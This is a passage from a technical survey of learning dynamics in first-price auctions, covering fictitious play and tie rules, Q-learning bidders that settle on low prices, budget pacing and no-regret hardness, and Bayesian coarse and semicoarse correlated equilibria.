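Heymann's repair gives both bidders a payoff of zero when they tie. In the payoff table, this changes only the three entries for equal bids, from 0.750, 0.667 and 0.583 to 0.600, 0.533 and 0.467, each now the lowest in its row. When a bid becomes too common, both of the other bids gain on it, so the bidders soon leave it. Under the even split, only one of the other bids gained on it while the other fell further behind, which widened the swings.

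Heymann proves that with this rule, continuous-time fictitious play converges from every starting point for two symmetric bidders with independent values, any finite list of values and any grid of bids. The proof shows that bids settle one value at a time, from the lowest value up. Bidders with higher values eventually stop bidding below the range used at a lower value, so a bidder competes only with a rival who has the same value or a lower one, and the bids at lower values have already settled. The equilibrium bids at each value are consecutive grid levels that all earn the same expected payoff.

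The payoff of a bid in this block depends on how often the rival bids strictly less. If a bid earns too little, bidders stop making it. If they switch to lower bids, its chance of winning rises until it is a best reply again. They cannot skip to a higher bid for long. A higher bid is worth its price only because it beats the bids in between, and those become a smaller share of past bids once nobody makes them.

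The theorem requires that nobody bids at or above their own value. Suppose both bidders have value 0.5 and the only bids are 0 and 1. If both bid 1, they tie and pay nothing, and neither gains by switching to 0. The modified rule would therefore leave them stuck at 1, a bid that makes no sense in a real auction.

Real auctioneers don't refuse to sell after a tie, so the result is useful only if its limit is also nearly an equilibrium under the usual rule. Heymann bounds the gain from changing one's bid by the maximum, over all bids, of half the profit from a bid times the probability that the rival makes exactly that bid. This bound is small if the rival's bids are well spread out, but not in general, because a bidder with the lowest value always settles on a single bid, however fine the grid. In the example the bound is 1/3, since the rival bids 0 two thirds of the time.

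A different argument gives a bound that does shrink with the grid step. Under the even split, a bidder might gain by tying with a popular bid. Bidding one grid step more would beat that bid every time, and under the modified rule this higher bid earns no more than the equilibrium payoff. Tying therefore earns at most one grid step more than the equilibrium payoff, provided that the grid extends up to the bidders' values.

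The modified rule hardly helps on the coarse grid of the example. It leads to probabilities of 25%, 32% and 43% for the three bids. In the original auction, a bidder who uses this mix could still gain 0.8% by switching, about as much as on the cycle. With the modified rule, however, a finer grid guarantees a smaller error.

### The earlier experiments

Heymann's theorem came after experiments in which fictitious play had done surprisingly well. In the 2024 preprint *A heuristic for estimating Nash equilibria in first-price auctions with correlated values*, Heymann and Mertikopoulos ran fictitious play with a payoff formula that treats a tie as a loss. They measured ε, the most that any bidder could gain, at any of its values, by bidding differently. For two bidders with values 0 or 1, equally likely, and 401 possible bids, ε was 0.00008 after 100,000 rounds. In ten randomly generated auctions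 with correlated values and 101 possible bids, ε ranged from 0.0005 to 0.0137 after a million rounds. The preprint gives the step size as 0.01/k in round k, but this is probably a misprint, because the starting strategy would then still have about 87% of the weight after a million rounds.

A later version of *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria* (Heymann and Mertikopoulos, 2026) compared three tie rules for the auction with values 0 and 1, in which tied bidders received nothing, half the item each, or a whole item each. Only the rule that gave tied bidders nothing led to bids close to the known equilibrium of the continuous auction. With this rule, ε was again small in 20 more random auctions with correlated values. In another test, a hidden coin toss decided whether both values came from the range 0 to 2/3 or from 1/3 to 1, and ε was 0.000012.

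These experiments go well beyond the theorem, which does not cover correlated values or bidders who differ from one another. But a small ε alone does not show that a run has settled. On Heymann's cycle, the recorded frequencies have an ε between 0.005 and 0.008, and two of the ten random auctions in the preprint ended with an ε of at least 0.005. The later version plots each bidder's payoffs over its bid distribution, which makes any remaining deviation easier to see.

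### Other learning rules in the same auction

Heymann's theorem does not cover gradient ascent, but we can work out from the payoff table how gradient ascent on the bid probabilities behaves near the equilibrium. If both bidders share a strategy and take very small steps, they spiral outwards, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 2.5 with every turn. This is the only symmetric equilibrium, so they cannot settle anywhere else. With the modified tie rule, they spiral inwards. Bichler and colleagues used the modified rule in their grid experiments, so their results do not show how gradient ascent would fare under an even split.

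Multiplicative weights does no better under an even split. In *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) proved that in rock-paper-scissors games, the time averages of the continuous version of multiplicative weights approach the same cycle as fictitious play.

Bidders who give recent rounds more weight also keep cycling, but their cycles do not grow longer over time. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) shows that their average play converges, though generally not to the equilibrium. As forgetting slows, the long-run averages in Heymann's auction approach 26%, 25% and 50% for the three bids, compared with 31%, 23% and 46% in equilibrium. An observer who saw only the averages could easily conclude that the bidders had nearly learned the equilibrium. Benaïm and colleagues suggest that this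 explains why prices in some laboratory markets cycled while their averages matched the theory.

All these calculations assume that the two bidders share a strategy. When they learn independently, each bidder's gradient depends only on the rival's probabilities, as in matching pennies, so the equilibrium cannot attract gradient learners under either tie rule. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Krishna and Sjöström, 1995) proves that in almost all two-player games, fictitious play that repeats a fixed sequence of actions does not converge to an equilibrium where both players mix more than two actions. Heymann's convergence theorem is consistent with this result because its bidders have identical records, which is a special case. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026), a cycle between players with separate strategies is stable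 under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under continuous-time multiplicative weights.

The even split is harmless when bidders do not need to randomize. Hon-Snir, Monderer and Sela (1996) studied repeated first-price auctions in *A Learning Approach to Auctions*, where each bidder's value stays fixed and tied bidders share the profit. They proved that fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in finite time if bidders always bid below their value and keep their last bid whenever it is still a best reply. Bidders also do not randomize in the standard auction with continuous values. In Heymann's example, values are random but take so few levels that many bidders share the same value, and those bidders can avoid ties only by randomizing.

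## Q-learning bidders and bidders with budgets

In most of the successful experiments, bidders know, or can estimate from many simulated auctions, what every possible bid would earn against their rivals' current strategies. Bidding programs in real markets often learn only whether they won and what they paid, and many must stay within a budget. Either restriction can keep learning bidders away from equilibrium.

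### A table of estimated payoffs

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, does not use a gradient. The bidder keeps a table with one number, Q(b), for every possible bid b. The number estimates the long-run payoff from bidding b now. After the bidder bids b and earns r, it changes that entry and leaves the others alone:

$$Q(b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(b) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b'} Q(b')\right].$$

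The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rounds count. The bidder usually makes the bid with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it explores by bidding at random.

Suppose two bidders value the item at 1 and both keep bidding 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 per round on average, so with γ = 0.99 the entry for 0.30 settles at 0.35/(1 − 0.99) = 35. If one of them occasionally tries a bid that never wins, that bid earns nothing in the current round, but the formula adds the discounted value of the best bid in the next round. The entry for the losing bid therefore approaches 0.99 × 35 = 34.65, only 1% below the entry for 0.30.

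### Low bids in first-price auctions

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) let two Q-learners with value 1 bid against each other, choosing from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. They set α to 0.05 and γ to 0.99, and started every Q-value higher than anything a bid could earn, so the bidders tried all the bids early on. The probability of exploring started at 2.5% and shrank steadily. For each auction format, they ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each.

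In second-price auctions the bidders always ended up bidding 0.95, the equilibrium. In first-price auctions both bidders bid 0.95 or both bid 0.90 in equilibrium, but the average price was 0.24, with large differences between runs. No-regret bidders could not stay at such low prices. If both bid 0.25, each earns 0.375 per round, but either could earn 0.70 by always bidding 0.30 instead.

The bidders might have stopped exploring too early, since with these settings each makes only about 125 random bids in the whole run, nearly all in the first 25,000 rounds. Banchio and Skrzypacz therefore also ran each format for 100 million rounds with a constant exploration probability of 0.1%. The first-price bidders no longer settled on one bid, but they spent most of their time moving among several low ones.

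### How the bids stay low

Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low prices to what happens after one bidder outbids the other. Suppose both bid 0.30 and bidder 1 discovers that 0.35 wins every auction and earns 0.65. It switches to 0.35. Bidder 2 now loses, so its entry for 0.30 falls until another bid has a higher entry. After trying a few bids, it may also move to 0.35. Each bidder then wins half the auctions again and earns 0.325 on average, so the entry for 0.35 drifts down towards 32.5. Bidder 1 has not bid 0.30 for a while, so its entry for that bid is still close to 35, and it goes back to 0.30. If bidder 2 happens to return to 0.30 at about the same time, they share the auctions at the old price.

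In a second-price auction, a bidder that outbids a rival's 0.30 pays 0.30 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95. Nothing keeps the winning bid near the rival's, so the next time the two bidders make the same bid, that bid tends to be higher.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested other explanations. One was that the results might differ because the second-price auction has a bid that is best whatever the rival does and the first-price auction does not. They tried auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. None of these has such a bid, yet the bidders reached equilibrium more often as the weight on the losing bid rose. Another explanation was that random exploration may miss the few higher bids that are profitable in a first-price auction, but limiting exploration to neighboring bids hardly changed the results. When they biased the bidders' exploration toward low bids, however, prices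 fell below equilibrium in second-price auctions too.

The first-price result also held under some changes to the auction. Low prices became rarer with a third bidder but returned when γ rose to 0.999. When Banchio and Skrzypacz added a rival who bids at random between 0 and 1, the two learners mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65, although 0.50 would have earned them the most.

### Telling the loser the winning bid

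Low prices disappeared when the bidders received more information. A loser who learns the winning bid can work out what every possible bid would have earned and update the whole table in every round. In the example, once both bidders bid 0.35, the entry for 0.30 falls quickly because a bid of 0.30 would now lose, so neither bidder has a reason to return to it. In 500 runs with these updates, first-price bids ended close to equilibrium. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when its ad exchange moved to first-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that keep track of past bids might use it to coordinate.

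In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) develop a general theory of this effect, which they call spontaneous coupling, using a continuous-time approximation of the learning process. Two learners that explore independently still end up with correlated errors in their tables, because each one's payoff depends on what both do. The errors last because a learner rarely updates the entries for actions it rarely takes. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that updates all its entries at the same speed learns to avoid dominated actions, meaning those that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Avoiding dominated actions is not enough to reach equilibrium in a first-price auction, because a bid of 0.30 is the best reply to 0.25 and so is not dominated.

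### Do the low bids last?

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that the low prices eventually go away when two Q-learners with the same value keep exploring. The result holds for any auction whose price lies between the losing and the winning bid. If the bidders explore with a constant probability, the share of time they spend at equilibrium tends to 100% as that probability goes to zero. If they never explore, they can stay at any shared bid forever.

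Both results can hold because convergence may take an extremely long time. Equilibrium is secure only when the entries for all lower bids have fallen below the value of the equilibrium bid. At 0.95 each bidder earns 0.025 per round, which gives an entry of 2.5. Undercutting and outbidding gradually lower the other entries, but each time a bidder explores an unprofitable low bid, that bid's entry rises back towards the highest one, as in the 34.65 example.

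Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk in which each exploratory bid moves the bidders one step towards equilibrium, one step away, or not at all. Suppose equilibrium is 20 steps away. If 30% of exploratory bids lead towards it and 20% lead away, their formula gives an average of 180 exploratory bids to reach it. If the percentages are swapped, the average is about 99,500. A higher discount factor increases the number of steps and also makes steps towards equilibrium less likely relative to steps away, so in their simulations of price competition the time needed rises very steeply with the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.75, lowering the learning rate first lengthens the time to equilibrium, then shortens it sharply, and then lengthens it again.

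In *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023) reproduced the low first-price bids with the original settings and then changed them. They ran each version 100 times for 500,000 auctions.

| Starting entries | Discount factor | Exploration | Result in first-price auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | Fades out | Low bids |
| 100 | 0.25 | Fades out | Higher bids, closer to equilibrium |
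| 100 | 0.99 | Constant | Cycles that often return to low bids |
| 0 | 0.99 | Constant | Equilibrium |

The last two versions differ only in their starting entries. This fits Xu and Zhao's account, because bidders who start from zero have no inflated entries to wear down. Bids also rose when the two learners used different settings. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a paper on price competition, proves that Q-learners who start with random entries can lock in high prices with positive probability if they learn little enough while exploring.

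In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten factors at once in 1,024 simulations of 100,000 auctions each, again with bidders whose value is always 1. Average revenue was almost the same in first-price auctions (0.819) and second-price auctions (0.813). Going from two to four bidders raised revenue by about 0.17, and raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered it by about 0.09. The learning rate and the starting entries of the Q-table had negligible effects, which contradicts the table above. Updating the whole Q-table lowered revenue by about 0.07, the opposite of what Banchio and Skrzypacz found.

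Averaging over so many combinations could hide a strong effect in one of them, but Rawat's largest estimates imply a first-price shortfall of only about 0.02 even for two bidders with the high discount factor who update one entry at a time. Banchio and Skrzypacz found 0.71. Exploration is the most likely reason for the difference. Rawat's bidders begin by bidding entirely at random, and on the linear schedule they make about 45,000 random bids, compared with 125 for Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidders. Their discount factor is also lower, and Xu and Zhao's analysis suggests that this speeds up convergence. The studies agree that patient Q-learners bid less, but they disagree about the effects of starting values and feedback, so they don't support a general rule about either.

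### Other learners with the same information

Seeing only the payoff of the bid it made, as a "bandit" learner does, does not by itself lead a bidder to bid low. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, is a version of multiplicative weights that makes up for the missing information by dividing each payoff by the probability of the bid that earned it. For example, a payoff of 0.5 from a bid it makes 1% of the time counts as 50. Rare bids therefore get rare but large updates, and on average every bid's estimate moves at the same speed, which is close to the condition in Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem.

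In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, two Exp3 bidders quickly reached equilibrium. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder reached it more slowly. Most other pairs of common bandit algorithms also reached equilibrium. The exceptions involved UCB1, which favors bids it has rarely tried, and ε-greedy, which led to prices below equilibrium against some Q-learners.

They also tested random values, with three bidders who drew values from 21 levels and each ran a separate Exp3 learner for every level. After ten million auctions, their bids closely followed the Bayes-Nash equilibrium that SODA had computed. The bidders learned independently and with far less information than in the grid experiments, but they needed about ten thousand times as many rounds as the 1,000 iterations SODA was allowed.

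Rawat found that a different bandit algorithm, LinUCB, did worse. It models a bid's payoff as a linear function of what the bidder observes, and it makes the bid with the highest optimistic estimate. In Rawat's auctions with random values, average revenue from LinUCB bidders was about 0.41 in first-price auctions and 0.51 in second-price auctions. Equilibrium revenue in these auctions is the same in both formats, so the bidders were not at equilibrium in at least one of them.

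### Bidders who maximize their return

Low revenue in a first-price auction can also be an equilibrium outcome if bidders do not maximize profit. An advertiser usually gives a bidding firm a budget and judges it by its return on investment, which is profit divided by cost. Bidding one's value is still best in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, a lower bid raises the return on every win, so bidders reduce their bids further. Bichler and colleagues derive the equilibrium for two such bidders with uniform values and a minimum price of 0.05:

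$$\beta(v)=\frac{v}{1+\ln(v/0.05)}.$$

A bidder with value 1 bids 0.25, while one who maximizes profit bids 0.50. Three Exp3 bidders with this objective again learned the equilibrium bids, and first-price revenue was well below second-price revenue. A seller who saw only the low prices could mistake them for a sign of collusion.

### Budgets and return targets

Many advertising programs use pacing, which means they multiply every value by a number, the pacing multiplier, to get their bid. They lower the multiplier when they are spending too fast and raise it when they are spending too slowly.

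A bidder with a budget may be unable to guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. Suppose it has 50 units of money, and each of 100 auctions has a price of 1. The item is worth 2 in the first 50 auctions. In the last 50 it is worth either 4 or nothing, and the bidder doesn't know which in advance. If the bidder spends x units early and the later items are worth 4, it misses a profit of 2x. If they are worthless, it misses 50 − x. Whatever x is, it misses at least 33 in one of the two cases. With 100 times as many auctions and 100 times the budget, it would miss 100 times as much, so its average regret does not go to zero.

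This example depends on values that change unpredictably over time. If the auctions and the rivals' bids are alike from round to round, a single bidder with a budget can avoid regret. But when the rivals also learn, their bids change.

Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, prove that in this situation achieving low regret for every bidder is computationally intractable in general. In their model, n bidders compete in T second-price auctions. The bidders' values come from the same joint distribution in each round, independently of earlier rounds, but may be correlated across bidders. Each bidder picks its multiplier before seeing its value and aims to maximize profit within a budget. Its regret is measured against the best set of auctions it could have won with that budget, given its rivals' actual bids.

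Take any efficient procedure for choosing the multipliers, any fixed ε between 0 and 1, and any number of auctions T that grows at least in proportion to n but no faster than a polynomial in n. Unless efficient randomized algorithms can solve PPAD-hard problems, there are arbitrarily large markets in which at least one bidder has

$$\text{expected regret} > \frac{T}{C\,n^{\varepsilon}} \quad\text{or}\quad \text{expected overspending} > \frac{T}{C\,n^{\varepsilon}},$$

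where C is a constant. The theorem holds even if the platform chooses all the multipliers centrally. A second theorem gives the same bound for bidders who maximize the total value they win, subject to a minimum ratio of value to spending.

The proof starts from a link between regret and instability. For a bidder with a budget and multiplier α, let μ = 1/α − 1. If the bidder's payoff varies smoothly with its spending and it stays within its budget, its regret is at least

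$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2 - \bar v,$$

where σ measures the smoothness, μ̄ is the average of μ, and v̄ is the highest possible value of an item. A multiplier that keeps swinging therefore costs the bidder money in proportion to the number of auctions. If every bidder had low regret and kept to its budget, the multipliers would have to be nearly constant. Yang and colleagues show how to extract an approximate pacing equilibrium from them, in which each bidder either spends its whole budget or bids its full value. Computing such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so an efficient procedure cannot produce one in every market.

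Like the earlier hardness results, this one concerns the worst case in large markets. It does not cover first-price auctions or exponentially long sequences of auctions, which would give bidders time to find an equilibrium by brute force. But Yang and colleagues also simulated a market with only three bidders, based on an example by Renato Paes Leme and colleagues, in which pacing fails. The market has three kinds of item. Bidder 1 wins the first at a price set by bidder 3, bidder 2 wins the second at a price set by bidder 1, and bidder 3 wins the third at a price set by bidder 2. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and lowers its own. Bidder 3 then pays less and raises its multiplier, so bidder 1 pays more and has to lower its multiplier again. Under several common pacing rules, the multipliers cycled and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions.

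Some weaker guarantees hold. Yang and colleagues cite a proof by Balseiro and Gur that pacing can converge when values are independent and the market satisfies a strong monotonicity condition. Gaitonde and colleagues showed that even without convergence, gradient-based pacing achieves at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, a measure of total value that takes budgets into account. First-price auctions may also work better than second-price auctions when bidders have budgets. In Rawat's simulations with pacing, they raised more revenue, the reverse of the result for bandit learners.

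### Evidence from advertising markets

It is hard to tell from market data which of these simulations is closest to real bidding. Bichler and colleagues report that after ad exchanges switched to first-price auctions, some studies found lower bids and some exchanges reported large revenue losses. Slow adjustment, low bids like those of the Q-learners, and bidders who maximize their return could each explain this. The exchanges also switched at different times, while demand was changing, and nobody outside the firms knows what an ad was worth to each bidder.

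In 2015 Denis Nekipelov, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos inferred advertisers' unknown values from Microsoft's search auction data by assuming that the advertisers had low regret. Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser ten more clicks for an extra $8, and a lower bid would have lost ten clicks and saved $5. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between 50 and 80 cents to it. If no value fits all such comparisons, the smallest regret that makes some value fit measures how far the advertiser is from regret-free bidding.

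Ipsen and Skoulakis cite two studies as evidence that online learning algorithms model real bidding accurately. Low regret is a weak test of equilibrium, since it is also consistent with the copied-bid outcome, where the price is about a quarter of the competitive one. The method picks the value that gives the advertiser the lowest regret, and it assumes that the advertiser maximizes profit, but a program with a return target does not. Search auctions also charge winners according to the bids below theirs, so low regret there is not direct evidence about first-price auctions.

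## Explanations from the set of outcomes that learning allows

Bidders with budgets or little feedback may have good reasons to miss the equilibrium. It is harder to explain why ordinary gradient learners find it in the standard first-price auction. One kind of explanation starts from a property that the learning rule guarantees, such as vanishing regret, and works out which long-run outcomes have that property. If all of these outcomes lie close to the equilibrium, the bidders must end up near it on average, whatever path their bids take. Vanishing regret does not guarantee this when both bidders know that the item is worth 1, because the copied-bid outcome has no regret but a very low price. With private, randomly drawn values, whether vanishing regret is enough depends on the prior.

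### No-regret outcomes with private values

A Bayesian coarse correlated equilibrium (BCCE) is a joint distribution σ over whole bid functions. A common source draws one bid function for each bidder, s₁ to sₙ. Each bidder then learns its own value, but not which functions the source drew, and either bids what its function prescribes or commits to some fixed bid b′. In a BCCE nobody gains by committing. For every bidder i, every value vᵢ and every bid b′,

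$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(s_i(v_i),\,s_{-i}(v_{-i}))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[u_i(b',\,s_{-i}(v_{-i}))\big],$$

where the averages run over the source's draws and the rivals' values. Learning bidders have no common source, but the round number does the same job. Picking a past round at random gives the bid functions that everyone used in that round. If each bidder's average regret goes to zero at every value, the record of past rounds approaches the set of BCCEs.

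Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, measured how far from equilibrium the outcomes in this set can be. Because the conditions above are linear in σ, a linear program can search for the BCCE whose bids have the largest average squared distance from the equilibrium bids. With two bidders and 21 levels each for values and bids, that program would have more than 10⁵⁵ variables, so they solved a smaller one with about 194,000. The smaller program tracks only how often each pair of bids occurs at each pair of values. It may allow some outcomes that are not BCCEs, so the distance it gives can be too large but not too small.

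In all-pay auctions, the largest distance shrank roughly in proportion to the grid step for every prior tested. In first-price auctions, it shrank when the prior's cumulative distribution function F(v), the probability that a value is at most v, was concave, meaning that higher values are never more common than lower ones. For clearly non-concave priors, including normal distributions with a positive mean and a small variance, it stayed well above zero as the grid became finer.

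### Why the shape of the prior matters

Ahunbay and Bichler explain this pattern with a proof for the continuous auction. They first assume that the source always gives all bidders the same strictly increasing bid function. At each value, they consider only one alternative, committing to the equilibrium bid. The gain from committing can be negative at some values, but the proof supplies weights that make the weighted average gain equal to a measure of squared distance from the equilibrium.

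For two bidders with uniform values, the weight is (1 − v)/(2v). If both bid a quarter of their value, a bidder with value 0.4 wins 40% of the time and earns 0.12, but would win 80% of the time and earn 0.16 by committing to the equilibrium bid of 0.2. For a bidder with value 1, switching to the equilibrium bid would reduce the payoff from 0.75 to 0.50. Averaged equally over all values, the switch loses money, which is why this example counted against variational stability earlier. But the weights are larger at low values, and the weighted average gain is +0.0104, exactly half the average squared distance between v/4 and v/2. In a BCCE no commitment gains on average at any value, so the weighted average gain cannot be positive. The average squared distance must then be zero, and the equilibrium is the only BCCE of this kind. This holds for any reasonable prior and in both auction formats.

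The argument breaks down when bid functions have flat stretches, because bidders then tie and share the item. If two bidders both bid zero, each wins half the time for free and earns v/2. The table compares this with the payoff from committing to the equilibrium bid, which wins every time against a rival who bids zero.

| F(v) | Equilibrium bid | Payoff from that bid against a rival who bids 0 | Payoff if both bid 0 |
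|---|---|---|---|
| √v (low values common) | v/3 | 2v/3 | v/2 |
| v (uniform) | v/2 | v/2 | v/2 |
| v² (high values common) | 2v/3 | v/3 | v/2 |

With the first prior, bidders have a reason to abandon the shared low bid. With the last, Beta(2,1), competition is so strong that bidders profit less in equilibrium than they would by sharing the item for free. The comparison has the same result for any number of bidders. For strictly concave F, Ahunbay and Bichler prove that the equilibrium is the only BCCE, even when the shared bid function can have flat stretches.

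The uniform prior is the borderline case, which their proof does not cover, but the set still shrank in their computations. With 21 values and bids at exactly half of each value, the worst BCCE had both bidders bidding zero in one round out of 43 and playing the equilibrium in the others.

In an all-pay auction, bidders with low values rarely win, so they bid very little. With two bidders, the equilibrium bid as a share of the value is smaller than the probability that the rival has a lower value, which averages one half. Against a rival who bids zero, the equilibrium bid therefore earns more than half the value on average, whatever the prior. Bidding zero as well and sharing the item earns only half, so the proof for all-pay auctions needs only mild conditions on the prior.

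These results carry over to grids, with an error that vanishes as the grid becomes finer, but the guaranteed rate is slow. For two bidders and F(v) = √v, their formula guarantees an average squared distance below 0.01 in a first-price auction only with about 640,000 grid steps. The grid theorem also assumes that the source always gives all bidders the same bid function. A program can ensure this through self-play, drawing one bid function per round with multiplicative weights and calculating payoffs as if everyone used it. For bidders who learn independently, Ahunbay and Bichler have only the computations.

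### Low-price outcomes under convex priors

For Beta(2,1), they give an explicit BCCE that differs from the equilibrium. In 0.1% of cases, everyone with a value above 0.22 bids zero, and bidders with lower values respond optimally. Otherwise, everyone bids two-thirds of their value. A bidder with value 1 earns 0.33348 on average, and no fixed bid would earn it more than 0.33334.

Such a rare deviation would hardly matter to a seller, but the same construction works with a weight of 5% if the cutoff rises to 0.41. A bidder with value 1 then earns 0.3375, compared with 0.3336 from the best fixed bid. The bidders do not want to commit to a fixed bid because a bid low enough to exploit the cheap rounds loses too often in the rest, while a bidder who always bids the equilibrium amount pays too much in the cheap rounds.

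Prices can fall much further when values bunch around a few levels. In another of their examples, each value is equally likely to be close to 1 or close to 1.2, and both bidders submit the same randomly drawn bid. The average price is 0.55, compared with about 1.05 in equilibrium. A bidder with the lower value earns 0.224, while the best fixed bid would earn 0.16. A bidder with the higher value earns 0.324, while the best fixed bid would earn 0.32.

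Ahunbay and Bichler conclude that vanishing regret cannot rule out collusion in first-price auctions. Gradient learners reach equilibrium under normal and other non-concave priors, so something besides vanishing regret must keep them away from these low-price outcomes. A natural candidate is vanishing internal regret, which leads to correlated equilibria. In the computations, the correlated equilibria moved close to the Bayes-Nash equilibrium under every prior tested. But gradient ascent does not guarantee vanishing internal regret.

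### What gradient ascent guarantees beyond no regret

In 2025 Ahunbay and Bichler defined an equilibrium that lies between the two and matches what gradient ascent guarantees. Like the later proof for bidders with known values, their argument uses a bounded function h whose average rate of change cannot stay positive. Here h can be any smooth function of a bidder's strategy whose gradient never points towards negative probabilities. As the bidder follows its payoff gradient in small steps, h changes at a rate equal to the inner product of the two gradients. This rate is also the payoff the bidder would gain, per unit of change, by shifting its strategy along the gradient of h. In the long run, the bidder therefore has no regret about any small shift along the gradient of such a function.

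External regret is the case where h measures closeness to a particular bid. The gradient of h then points towards that bid, and the shift amounts to committing to it. Other functions give additional conditions. Ahunbay and Bichler use quadratic functions because the conditions then depend only on how often each combination of bids occurs, and a linear program can handle them.

A quadratic function is defined by a matrix Q and a vector q. Together they give a rate

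$$d(a',a)=Q(a',a)+q(a')$$

at which the bidder moves probability to action a′ when it is playing a. The rates must satisfy three conditions:

1. For each a, the rates d(a′, a) add up to zero over all a′, so the shift neither creates nor destroys probability.
2. d(a′, a) is not negative when a′ differs from a, so the shift takes probability only from the action being played.
3. Q is symmetric, as the second derivatives of a function must be.

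A joint distribution σ of actions is a semicoarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and all rates that meet these conditions,

$$\sum_{a}\sigma(a)\sum_{a_i'} d(a_i',a_i)\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\ \le\ 0.$$

The third condition, which separates this concept from correlated equilibrium, implies that the rates around any loop of three actions have the same total in both directions. When there are three or more actions, "Play 3 whenever I would have played 2, and change nothing else" fails this test because no rate in the opposite direction balances the rate from 2 to 3, but "Whenever I would have played 2, flip a coin between 1 and 3" passes.

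All allowed deviations are combinations of two kinds. In one, the player picks a set of actions and replaces each with a uniformly random action from outside the set. In the other, the player arranges some actions in a circle and replaces each with one of its two neighbors, chosen by a coin flip. Ahunbay and Bichler also prove that no other deviation of this linear type could be added for all games, because for each one there is a game in which gradient learners cycle and would have gained from it.

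### An example with three actions

Suppose player 1 chooses T or B and earns 0 either way. Player 2 chooses L, M or R, and earns 1 by playing L against T or R against B. It earns 0 otherwise, so it always earns 0 by playing M.

Suppose the four combinations (T, L), (B, R), (T, M) and (B, M) each occur a quarter of the time. Player 2 earns 0.5 on average. Always playing L would earn 1 whenever player 1 plays T, which also averages 0.5, and always playing R would average the same. Player 2 therefore has no external regret, and the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium even though player 2 wastes half of its moves on M.

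Now let player 2 replace M with a coin flip between L and R, and leave L and R as they are. With the actions in the order L, M, R, the matrix and vector are

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac12&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ 0&\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad q=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-\tfrac12\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix is symmetric. The column for M gives the rates ½, −1 and ½ once q is added, and the columns for L and R give only zeros, so all three conditions hold. The coin flip earns 0.5 on average each time it replaces M. Player 2 plays M half the time, so the total gain is 0.25 and the outcome is not a semicoarse equilibrium. The same calculation applies to any positive probability of M, so player 2 never plays M in a semicoarse equilibrium. Player 2 also stops playing M under gradient ascent, because M always has the lowest payoff, or ties for it, and loses probability until none is left.

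The same kind of deviation removes the low-price outcome for Beta(2,1). In the version with a weight of 5%, a bidder with value 1 who bids zero shares the item with rivals who have values above 0.41 and loses to the rest, earning 0.417. If it replaces only its zero bids with a new random bid between 0 and 1 each time, it wins almost every time and earns at least 0.49. It also keeps its equilibrium profit in the other 95% of cases, whereas a fixed bid cannot achieve both.

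### Known values and the spacing of bids

When bidders know each other's values, the new concept rules out outcomes far from Nash equilibrium only in some cases. If at least three bidders share the highest value, every semicoarse equilibrium consists of Nash equilibria, which is how Ahunbay and Bichler obtained the convergence result for that case. With only two such bidders, the result depends on how the allowed bids are spaced. When both have value 1 and can bid 0, 1/50, 2/50 and so on up to 1, some semicoarse equilibria lie far from the Nash equilibrium. When the allowed bids are the squares of these numbers, both bidders choose from the top two bids in the computed worst case.

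Deviations to a random higher bid explain the difference. On an even grid, such a bid earns no more than sharing the item at zero, as in the earlier example with values of 5. The squared grid has more low bids, so the random bid earns 0.66 instead of 0.5. Duplicating or crowding bids has little or no effect on correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, but it affects gradient ascent, which spreads probability over individual bids.

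Gradient learners still end up at competitive prices on the even grid, as the June 2026 theorem showed with cubic functions.

### The extension to private values

In October 2026 Bürgermeister and colleagues extended the concept to private values. A Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of values and bids that meets three requirements. The values must occur as often as the prior prescribes. A bidder's own bid must tell it nothing about its rivals' values beyond what its own value tells it. Finally, no bidder may gain from an allowed deviation at any value:

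$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b'} d(b',b_i)\,u_i(b',b_{-i}\mid v_i)\ \Big|\ v_i\Big]\le 0.$$

The rates d must satisfy the same three conditions as before and may differ from value to value. The resulting set contains all Bayesian correlated equilibria and lies inside the set of BCCEs. Bürgermeister and colleagues prove that the record of past play approaches this set if all bidders use projected gradient ascent with exact gradients and step sizes that shrink suitably, for instance in proportion to 1/√t.

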